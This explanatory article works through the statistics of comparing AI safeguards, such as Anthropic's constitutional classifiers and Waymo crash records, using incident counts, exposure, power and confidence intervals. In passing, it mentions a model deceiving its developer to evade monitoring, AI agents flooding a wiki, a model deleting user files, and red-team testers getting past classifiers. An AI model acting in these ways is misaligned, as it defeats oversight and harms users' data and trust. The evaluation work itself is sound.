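# How much incident data is needed to tell AI safety practices apart

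## What is being compared, and what counts as evidence?

AI safety practices are the measures developers take to keep their systems from causing harm. They include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of systems in use, and company-wide rules on when to release a model. Developers often claim that one practice works better than another. These claims are hard to check, mostly because the harms that matter most are rare. With so few incidents, practices of quite different quality can have nearly the same record for a long time, and chance can make equally good practices look very different.

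Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this problem when it improved one of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both use classifiers, which are language models that read a conversation and stop it when it turns dangerous. In the older version, safeguard A, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the reply on its own. In the newer version, safeguard B, a single classifier reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. Testers working for bounties attacked both, and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to A and 2 in 226,000 queries to B. A weakness counted as serious only if it let testers extract answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed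 as an unprotected model's answer.

Thirteen incidents for A against two for B is weaker evidence in B's favor than it looks, because A came under attack far more often and luck could account for much of the remaining difference. The company also wants B to let through fewer incidents in real use, which the test addresses only indirectly.

### Safeguards, monitoring schemes and company practices

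Safeguards are the easiest practices to compare because a company can run A on some conversations and B on others in the same week, with the same model behind both. In Anthropic's test, however, A guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and B guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. That assumption is reasonable, but using the same model for both safeguards would have made it unnecessary.

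Monitoring schemes are harder to compare because a better scheme finds more incidents, which makes the company's record look worse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes. Suppose that 100 incidents happen each year, and that the old scheme catches 40 of them and the new one catches 80. Recorded incidents double although the danger is the same, because the reporting probability, the share of incidents that someone notices and records, has doubled. Automated monitors do miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

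Company-wide practices, such as a rule that a separate team must review every model before release, are even harder to compare. A company usually applies them everywhere at once, and their effects are hard to separate from those of its models, customers and habits. Ten million conversations at one company provide a lot of information about that company, but as evidence about the review rule, they are closer to one observation than to ten million.

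### Incidents, near misses and red-team findings

An incident is an event in real use in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way that someone had defined as unacceptable. Official definitions differ on whether harm must have happened. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm" events.

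The OECD's public monitor lists *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an "incident" because users lost data. It lists *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) as a "hazard" because nobody had yet reported any harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, defines incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that its "critical safety incidents" include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, whether or not anyone is harmed.

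Some misbehaviour fits none of the European Union code's reporting categories cleanly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes one example, in which AI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. OpenAI has since set out its own rules for disclosing such behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026).

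A company comparing practices A and B has to decide beforehand whether a dangerous answer counts as an incident if the user does nothing with it. It also has to decide whether a working attack that someone posts online and 300 people use counts as one incident or 300. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and includes later lawsuits and recalls in it. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. A comparison can work with either way of counting repeats, as long as it is the same for A and B. But 300 uses of one attack provide much less information about a safeguard than 300 separately discovered attacks would.

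Incidents are the most direct evidence because they happen to real people under real conditions. But there are few of them, and any harm they cause has already happened by the time they can be used as evidence.

Near misses are more common than incidents. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm. For instance, safeguard B might let through a dangerous reply that a second filter then catches. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines the term similarly. Some writers count near misses as incidents, including Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Near misses let a company start counting sooner and show where a defence failed. But they can stand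 in for harm only if about the same share of them turns into harm under both practices. If B stops clumsy attackers but misses skilled ones, its near misses could fall sharply while its incidents hardly change.

A red-team finding is a failure that testers provoked on purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment. The original aim was to learn what could go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how testers instead increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

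A red-team finding shows that a failure is possible and how to cause it, before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't show how often the failure would occur in real use, because testers choose what to try. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the measured rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model. Anthropic reported a similar problem in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of the safeguard. An improved version did better against previously collected attacks, but testers had devised those attacks against a different version, and Anthropic warned that the results might not be representative. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process.

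### Why a count is not a rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in units such as conversations, agent tasks or miles. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. These invented figures for a chatbot show what happens when people look only at the number of incidents.

| Month | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
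|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 million | 4 | 2 |
| June | 4 million | 8 | 2 |
| December | 12 million | 12 | 1 |

Between January and June the incident count doubles because use doubles, and each conversation is as safe as before. By December the count has tripled, but each conversation carries half the risk it did in January. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, observes that a doubling of reported harms could mean more failures, more use, better reporting or better detection, and that the count alone is not enough to tell which. Aviation has the same problem. *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a New York Times finding that near misses in a NASA database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or pilots had reported more.

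Adjusting for exposure narrows the gap between the two safeguards. Testers found 6.5 times as many serious weaknesses in A as in B, but A received about three times as many queries. Per million queries, they found 18.7 in A and 8.8 in B, so the rate ratio (B's rate divided by A's) is 0.47.

The rate of harm also depends on the unit of exposure. The US National Academies describe a pilot survey that recorded both flight legs and flight hours. For health care, Santoro lists several possible units: each output of the AI system, each clinical decision it informs, or each patient encounter that involves it. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms yield very different rates under different units.

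A change of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose practice A lets through 10 incidents in a million conversations of five messages each, and practice B lets through 12 in a million conversations of ten messages each. B has more incidents per conversation but fewer per message, so a company that chooses the unit after seeing the results can choose which practice looks better.

### How much luck can do

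Even a correctly calculated rate is unreliable when it is based on only two events, because small counts vary widely by chance. For example, suppose a cyclist averages three punctures a year, and neither her tyres nor the roads ever change. She will have no punctures in about one year in twenty, and six or more in about one year in twelve.

Those figures come from the Poisson model, which describes counts of events that occur independently and at a steady average rate over some exposure. The binomial model describes counts when exposure comes in separate trials, each with the same chance of an event, such as rides that may or may not end in a puncture. For rare events the two models give almost identical answers. Real counts vary more than either model predicts when events cluster, as when broken glass on the road causes several punctures in one week or an attack posted online causes a burst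 of incidents.

Now the cyclist rides equal distances on two brands of tyre and has six punctures on brand A and three on brand B. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that the brands are equally good. If they are, each of the nine punctures was as likely to happen on one brand as on the other, and B would have three or fewer about one time in four, so this result is weak evidence that B is better. Declaring B better when it is not would be a false positive. Researchers usually fix the risk of a false positive in advance, at 5% or sometimes 1%, the two levels that the clinicians' primer *Biostatistics* mentions. With nine punctures, the result would meet the 5% level only if the split were at least eight to one.

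The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose brand A averages six punctures over the distance and brand B averages three. A one-sided test for an improvement, at the 5% level, would detect this difference about 15% of the time. When a study has so little power, a result of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the brands are equal.

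A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly. It is a range of values for the true rate that are reasonably compatible with the data. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Under the Poisson model, the interval is 10 to 32 serious weaknesses per million queries for safeguard A and 1 to 32 for B. These intervals overstate the precision of the data because the model treats every query as an independent trial. Testers learn as they go, and Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial.

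### Below a limit, better, or better by how much?

People use figures like these to answer different questions, often without noticing which one they have asked.

Checking whether a system's rate is below a limit involves only that system. If Anthropic had set a limit of 50 serious weaknesses per million test queries, both safeguards would pass, since both intervals end at 32. A test can show that a rate is below a limit even if it finds no failures. Kaur calculates that no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, puts the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That is enough to show that a system meets a limit of 1%, but not that it meets a limit of 0.1%.

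Both safeguards clear the limit, but whether B is better than A is a harder question, and the same data do not settle it. B received about a quarter of all the queries. If the two safeguards were equally good, each of the 15 weaknesses would have had about a one-in-four chance of turning up in B, and B would end with two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Kaur finds the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, where a test with 520 prompts for each model has only 22.6% power to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

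Before a company pays for B, which uses about 50% more computing than A, it most needs to know how much better B is. The estimated rate ratio is 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 2.1, so B might let through a twentieth as many attacks as A, or twice as many. An estimate with an interval is also harder to misread than a bare "significant" or "not significant". The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers who see intervals make fewer mistakes and are less inclined to state flatly that an effect exists or does not, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the truth. People misread all these terms often enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the misreadings, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

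An interval of this kind accounts only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing what happened in a test, inferring something about attacks in general, and judging that one system is safer. As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a comparison that no number of patients would make fair. Anthropic's comparison has a milder form of this problem because the model changed between A and B, and a more serious one because bounty hunters differ from real attackers. More test queries of the same kind would narrow the interval but fix neither problem.

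## How many incidents show that one practice is safer than another?

Anthropic's testers sent 921,000 queries to the two safeguards, but the comparison depends on the 15 serious weaknesses they found. When events are rare, the number of events limits how much a comparison can show, and more exposure helps mainly by producing more events. A company needs about 70 incidents across both practices to have a good chance of detecting a halved incident rate.

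### Every incident as a coin toss

Suppose a company sends half its conversations to safeguard A and half to safeguard B, then looks only at the conversations that ended in an incident. If the safeguards are equally good, each incident is equally likely to have come from A or B. If B's incident rate is half of A's, B produces one incident for every two of A's, so each incident has a one-in-three chance of being B's. In general, if the rate ratio r is B's rate divided by A's, each incident has an r/(1 + r) chance of being B's. B's count among N incidents then follows a binomial distribution with that probability.

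B's expected share of the incidents doesn't depend on the overall incident rate. If both safeguards became a thousand times safer, r and B's expected share would stay the same. The company would wait a thousand times longer for N incidents, but those incidents would be equally strong evidence about which safeguard is safer.

Statisticians call this the conditional test because it takes the total count as given. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace it to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski and repeat their example. A buyer of clover seed finds three weed seeds in a 100-gram sample from a sack, although a sample of the same size taken before shipping contained none. If the sack had not changed, each weed seed would have been equally likely to turn up in either sample. The chance of all three turning up in the same sample would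 then be 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so the buyer has only weak evidence that the sack changed.

The doubling in that sum makes the test two-sided, so a lopsided result in either direction counts as surprising. A company should normally use this version because a new safeguard can be worse than the old one.

By the same calculation, at least six incidents are needed for a difference between A and B to be significant at the 5% level. Five incidents, all under A, give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, while six give 3.1%. If B has two incidents, A needs at least ten for the difference to be significant.

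These thresholds are slightly too strict. Incident counts are whole numbers, so the test's actual risk of a false positive is usually below the 5% it allows. Gu, Ng and colleagues confirmed this in simulations in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* and recommended several alternatives. One correction they tested, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. With it, five incidents to none would be enough. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's own test lowers the probability in the clover example from 25% to 9%. The choice of test matters for a handful of incidents but makes little difference for a hundred.

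### Seventy incidents for a halved rate

Six incidents can be enough if they all happen under practice A, but a company can't count on that. If practice B's true incident rate is half of A's, the first six incidents will all happen under A only 9% of the time.

Now suppose the company has 72 incidents. The result is significant if B has 27 or fewer of them. If B's rate were half of A's, B would have 24 on average, and 27 or fewer about 81% of the time. So with 72 incidents, the test can detect a halved rate with roughly 80% power, the usual target.

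For other rate ratios, an approximate formula saves the trouble of searching for the right number. If p is the chance that an incident is B's, the total needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power is:

N ≈ [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

The denominator is the distance between B's true share and an even split. The numerator measures how far luck can move the observed share. Its 0.98 term limits the risk of a false positive, and the other term limits the risk of missing a real difference. If B's incident rate is half the other practice's, p is 1/3 and the formula gives 68 incidents, close to the exact answer.

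| Reduction in the incident rate | Rate ratio | Chance that an incident is B's | Incidents needed in total | Typical split, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% | about 12 | 11 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | about 70 | 47 to 23 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 44% | about 630 | 350 to 280 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47% | about 2,800 | 1,470 to 1,330 |

The first row uses exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable for such small counts. It also accounts for chance variation in the number of incidents, since a company can choose the exposure but not the count. If a company runs both safeguards long enough to expect 12 incidents, its power is 80%, averaged over the counts that might occur.

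Adding incidents can slightly lower the exact test's power. With 73 incidents, B's expected count is slightly higher but B must still have 27 or fewer, so the power dips just below 80%. Peña (2012) proved in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* that these dips disappear if the test settles borderline counts by a random draw. Few companies would want to judge a safeguard that way, and the dips are too small to affect planning.

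The steep rise down the table matters far more. A small improvement leaves incidents split almost evenly between the two practices, and the number of incidents needed grows with the square of the precision required. Detecting a 10% reduction takes more than four times as many incidents as detecting a 20% reduction. Most companies can therefore confirm large improvements from their incident records long before they can confirm modest ones, even though several modest improvements may add up to more.

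Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found that the power of a related kind of test also depends on the number of events. They held the number of rare events at 100 and raised the total number of observations from 200 to 2,000 by adding only non-events, and power levelled off well below 100%. When events made up half of every sample, power quickly approached 100% as the sample grew.

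Ninety cases were enough to show a difference in a medical study that Gu and colleagues use as an illustration. Stampfer and Willett compared heart disease in women who did and did not take hormones after menopause, over about 106,000 person-years. The two groups had nearly equal person-years, with 30 cases among users and 60 among non-users. If the rates were the same, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in a thousand studies. Nobody had assigned the women to the groups at random, so the test shows that the rates differed but not that hormones were the reason.

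### When one practice gets more use

If the two practices are equally safe, the chance that an incident occurred under B equals B's share of the total exposure. When B has t times as much exposure as A, that chance is t/(1 + t). If B's incident rate is r times A's, the chance becomes rt/(1 + rt). The test compares B's actual count with the count expected if the chance were t/(1 + t).

In Anthropic's test, B received 24.5% of the queries. With 15 weaknesses in total, the result would have been significant only if none were in B. For an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate with the same division of queries, the testers would have needed roughly 115 weaknesses, which would have taken nearly eight times as much testing at the rates they observed.

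Companies often try a new version on a small part of their traffic first, which is a sensible precaution but makes for a weak comparison. If B handles a tenth of the conversations, it would have 10% of the incidents if it were as safe as A, and 5.3% if its incident rate were half of A's. Telling these apart takes about 270 incidents, compared with about 70 when traffic is split evenly, and about three times as much total traffic. Even if B had no incidents, the difference would not be statistically significant until A had 36.

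Krishnamoorthy and Thomson give a milder example from aviation. One fleet of 20 planes uses an existing component that fails four times per 100 flying hours, and another fleet of ten uses a new one that may fail half as often. With a one-sided test and 90% power, the exact method requires 2,026 flying hours from the first fleet and 1,013 from the second. At those rates, the two fleets would have about 100 failures in total.

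### From incidents to waiting time

The number of conversations needed on each version is the total number of incidents needed divided by the sum of the two incident rates. If A causes 1 incident per million conversations and B causes 0.5, a million conversations on each version produce 1.5 incidents on average, so 70 incidents take about 47 million conversations per version. At 10 million conversations a day for each version, that takes just under five days. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per billion, it takes nearly 13 years.

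| Reduction in the incident rate | Starting from 1 per million | Starting from 1 per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day | 3 years |
| 50% | 5 days | 13 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 96 years |
| 10% | 5 months | 400 years |

No company will keep two safeguards unchanged for 13 years, let alone 400. For harms that happen once in a billion conversations, a developer can confirm from its own incident record only that a safeguard nearly eliminates the problem, and even that takes longer than most models stay in service. For harms that happen once in a million conversations, a large developer can detect a halved rate within a week, while one with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than a year. These times also assume that the company decides in advance how many conversations to include, since stopping as soon as the result looks significant requires a different test.

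Microsoft engineers routinely use this kind of calculation for the Azure cloud service. In *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) describe how the engineers apply the same test to counts of interruptions on machines with and without a software change. Pandey and colleagues also built a simulator that estimates how long a team needs to collect data before deciding whether to release the change.

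Azure's customers experienced about 10 interruptions per 100 machine-years, where a machine is a virtual computer they rent. Ten machines watched for ten days would have no interruptions 97% of the time, so a ranking based on such records would be mostly noise. To detect a fall from 10 to 5 interruptions per 100 machine-years, Azure would need about 470 machine-years of data on each version, which 10,000 machines would supply in 17 days.

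### Comparing with a known rate, and records with no incidents

Sometimes the old practice, A, has such a long record that its incident rate is effectively known. The company can then run only B and compare its incident count with the number A's rate predicts, which removes the chance variation in A's count. To detect a halved rate with 80% power, B has to run until A's rate predicts about 27 incidents. If B does halve the rate, it would have 13 or 14 by then. In a side-by-side comparison, B would have to run until A had 47 incidents, so knowing A's rate saves over 40% of B's exposure and all of A's. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers work this way.

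The smaller number of incidents is enough only if A's old rate is still accurate. Attackers learn, customers change and monitoring improves, so A's rate today can differ from last year's. Running both versions side by side exposes them to the same changes, and for AI systems this will often be worth the extra incidents it requires.

B may also have no incidents at all, but its rate could still be above zero. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n when n is above about 30. So after n trials without an incident, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n.

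This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They call it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

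*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of comparing a new practice with a known rate. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, a limit 12 times the old agent's risk. The old agent would also have caused no reaction in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's clean record is almost useless for comparing the two.

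If B has no incidents, that shows it is better only once B has been used enough that we would expect three incidents at the old rate. For the contrast agent, that takes 2,000 patients. For a safeguard with an old rate of 1 incident per billion conversations, it takes 3 billion conversations, or 300 days at 10 million a day. This is much less than 13 years, but it works only if B's incident rate is close to zero. If B halves the old rate, it has only a 22% chance of having no incidents in those 300 days.

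Winkler and colleagues object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. They start from a prior, a set of probabilities expressing beliefs held before seeing the data. Their prior for the new agent has the same average risk as the old agent, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old agent's. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the new agent's risk falls to 0.11%, which is below the old agent's rate.

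Most of the information in that result came from the prior rather than from the 167 patients. The prior that Winkler and colleagues chose gave the new agent about a 90% chance of being safer than the old one's average before anyone had tried it. They also show that several priors which statisticians regard as neutral give very different limits when there are no events. A company that reports this kind of result for a safeguard should therefore state its prior and show how the answer changes under a more sceptical one.

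### Why clustered incidents count for less

All these figures assume that incidents happen independently. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta-analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that this assumption is often implausible because one event can change the chance of the next in the same patient. AI incidents also violate it when people share attacks online.

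If every attack caused ten incidents, 70 incidents would amount to seven independent events, and a company would need 700 incidents to detect a halved rate. It would need even more if the clusters were uneven, because the number needed for independent incidents is multiplied by the average of the squared cluster sizes divided by the average cluster size. If nine attacks in ten cause one incident each and the tenth causes 91, the average is still ten, but the multiplier is 83 because the comparison depends on which safeguard the few big attacks happen to hit.

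Statisticians call this extra variation over-dispersion, and planners can easily overlook it. The designers of a trial of bedside air filtering for severe asthma calculated that they needed 222 patients to detect a 25% difference in attacks, assuming that attacks followed the Poisson model. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* reports that the counts varied 2.2 to 2.3 times as much as that model allows. The trial should have had more than 444 patients, and a more detailed calculation put the number between 524 and 600.

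Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the Poisson waiting time as a minimum. They also found that, on one common kind of over-dispersed data, the ordinary test missed about as many real differences as a test designed for such data when both had the same rate of false positives. The company still has to adjust the ordinary test's cutoff to its own data, because the true rate of false positives will no longer be the nominal 5%.

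Another remedy is to count distinct attacks instead of incidents. If attacks arise independently, about 70 distinct successful attacks are enough to detect a halved rate, no matter how often people reuse each one. But this count measures how many attacks work, and a safeguard that blocks half of them may prevent much more or much less than half of the harm.

### Proving a difference and choosing a practice

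A company with ten incidents still has to choose which safeguard to use. If it waits for a statistically significant difference before switching, it keeps the old safeguard in the meantime, which could also be the wrong choice.

The economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have made this objection about medical treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts their argument that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for the error rates researchers customarily accept. They propose judging a decision rule by its regret, meaning how much worse the outcome is than if the decision-maker had known the better option. The best rule by this standard, called the minimax-regret rule, has the smallest average regret in the worst case.

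Choosing the safeguard with the lower observed incident rate, and tossing a coin if they tie, does well by this standard. Suppose B's true incident rate is half of A's and the company has ten incidents in total from equal exposure. This rule would select B 86% of the time, while the exact test would declare B better only 10% of the time. If B's true rate is only 10% lower, the rule selects B just 56% of the time, but a wrong choice then does little harm.

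Choosing the option with the better results can take far less data than requiring a statistically significant difference. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) compares the two approaches for trials of a new drug against standard care. With 100 patients in each group, choosing the treatment with the better results had a worst-case average loss of 0.012. Requiring significance took 4,000 patients in each group to do about as well. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) gives a method for choosing the size of a trial based on the first approach, and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that trials sized this way are much smaller than conventional ones.

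If the company's ten incidents split 7 to 3 in favour of B, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.34, which is far from significant. The company can also calculate the probability that B has the lower incident rate, using a formula from *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016). With a flat prior, which treats every possible rate for each safeguard as equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 0.89.

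A 0.89 probability that B is safer is enough to justify switching from A if both safeguards cost the same and the company can easily switch back. The company should then use B and, if possible, keep A on part of the traffic to keep collecting evidence. B remains the better choice unless wrongly switching to it would be at least about eight times as bad as wrongly staying with A.

The two possible mistakes can differ in severity by more than that. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on the prior odds and how much worse one error is than the other. In one example, a regulator considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. By that standard, the company would need to be about 99% sure that B is better before switching. With ten incidents and a flat prior, a 9 to 1 split would be enough, but an 8 to 2 split would give a probability of only 97%.

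The figure of 0.89 also depends heavily on the flat prior, which rules out the possibility that the two safeguards are equally good. Suppose that in the company's experience one new safeguard in five halves the incident rate and the other four make no difference. A 7-to-3 split is 2.2 times as likely if B halves the rate as if B changes nothing, so the probability that B is better is about 36%. The company should still use B if it is free, since B cannot be worse under these assumptions, but a 36% chance of improvement may not justify the expense of 50% more computing, which Anthropic's newer safeguard needed.

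A public claim that B is safer calls for stronger evidence than a private decision to use it. Customers and regulators may not share the company's prior, and they usually see only the comparisons it chooses to publish. If 20 companies each tested a new safeguard that was no better than the old one, and each had ten incidents, three or four of them would find that at least seven of the ten happened under the old safeguard, and could announce an improvement.

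## How long did it take to compare driverless cars with human drivers?

Driverless cars are the AI application for which incidents, exposure and a benchmark are all public. Companies must report crashes to the US government, one company publishes its mileage, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Two researchers calculated how many miles the comparison would require, years before any fleet had driven that far, so we can compare their calculation with what happened.

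Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, opened its service to the public in 2020. It needed about three years to show fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and about four to build a record long enough to show fewer serious ones. After six years, its cars still haven't driven far enough for a separate test of fatal crashes.

### The calculation in 2016

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. For every 100 million miles Americans drove, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock used these human rates to answer three questions.

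| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

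The first row uses the rule of three, and the last compares against a known rate. Kalra and Paddock also say it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths, but a study of that size would miss the reduction half the time.

The estimates in years assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to 22 million miles a year. At that rate, driving the three distances calculated for deaths would take 12.5, 400 and 500 years. These figures were optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known. Many crashes go unreported, and the US death rate per mile had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

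Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling driverless cars, developers could not show by test-driving alone that the cars caused fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers. They recommended simulation and other forms of testing, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrived.

### 58 serious crashes expected, 3 observed

Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year the public service opened there. Nearly all the evidence in the comparison therefore comes from a service that was already carrying passengers, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

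By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo (2026) reported that they had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 observed. Waymo has since extended the data to June 2026 and 271 million miles, and reports 55 fewer crashes, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and still 3 observed.

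With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo had reported a 92% reduction in March 2026, but the rise from 92% to 95% is too small to show that the cars became safer. The latest count could also be slightly low, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

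The comparison took much less time than Kalra and Paddock's examples suggested, for two reasons. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, over nine times as much as their imagined fleet. The reduction is also far larger than the 20% in their example, so detecting it takes far fewer crashes.

Researchers could compare rates of less severe crashes first because those crashes are more common. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles but only 0.21 serious ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) recounts that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. At today's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 27 injury crashes over that distance and 1.5 serious ones. Even if Waymo had had no serious crashes by then, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would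 have had a 22% chance of the same result.

By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven about 50 million miles, over which the same benchmarks predict about ten serious crashes. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes had happened by then, the difference would be statistically significant.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately from the rest of its "serious injury or worse" category. The fleet's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's first target of 275 million, but that target applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At the national rate they used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths.

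If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a two-sided test would need about 660 million miles of driving for 80% power. At 4 million miles a week, reaching that total would take about two more years. If the cars only halve the death rate, the test would need about 2.5 billion miles, which would take more than ten more years.

### What no serious crashes in Atlanta can show

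In its June announcement, Waymo singled out Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none. Under the Poisson model, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none with probability e^(−1.2), or 0.30. Waymo also had 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have had, and 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Both reductions are statistically significant, which makes them better evidence than the absence of serious crashes.

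In the newer data, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The expected crash counts, calculated here from Waymo's published rates and percentages, show how much the strength of that evidence varies from city to city.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes observed | Chance of so few if no safer than humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
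| San Francisco | 82 million | 33 | 2 | under 1 in a billion |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | 0 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Phoenix | 92 million | 9.5 | 1 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Austin | 21 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

San Francisco has the highest number of serious crashes in the table and the strongest evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo would need to drive about 17 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash for the result there to be significant in a two-sided test.

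### Which crashes count

Waymo's crash counts come from its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, the order covered even very minor contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

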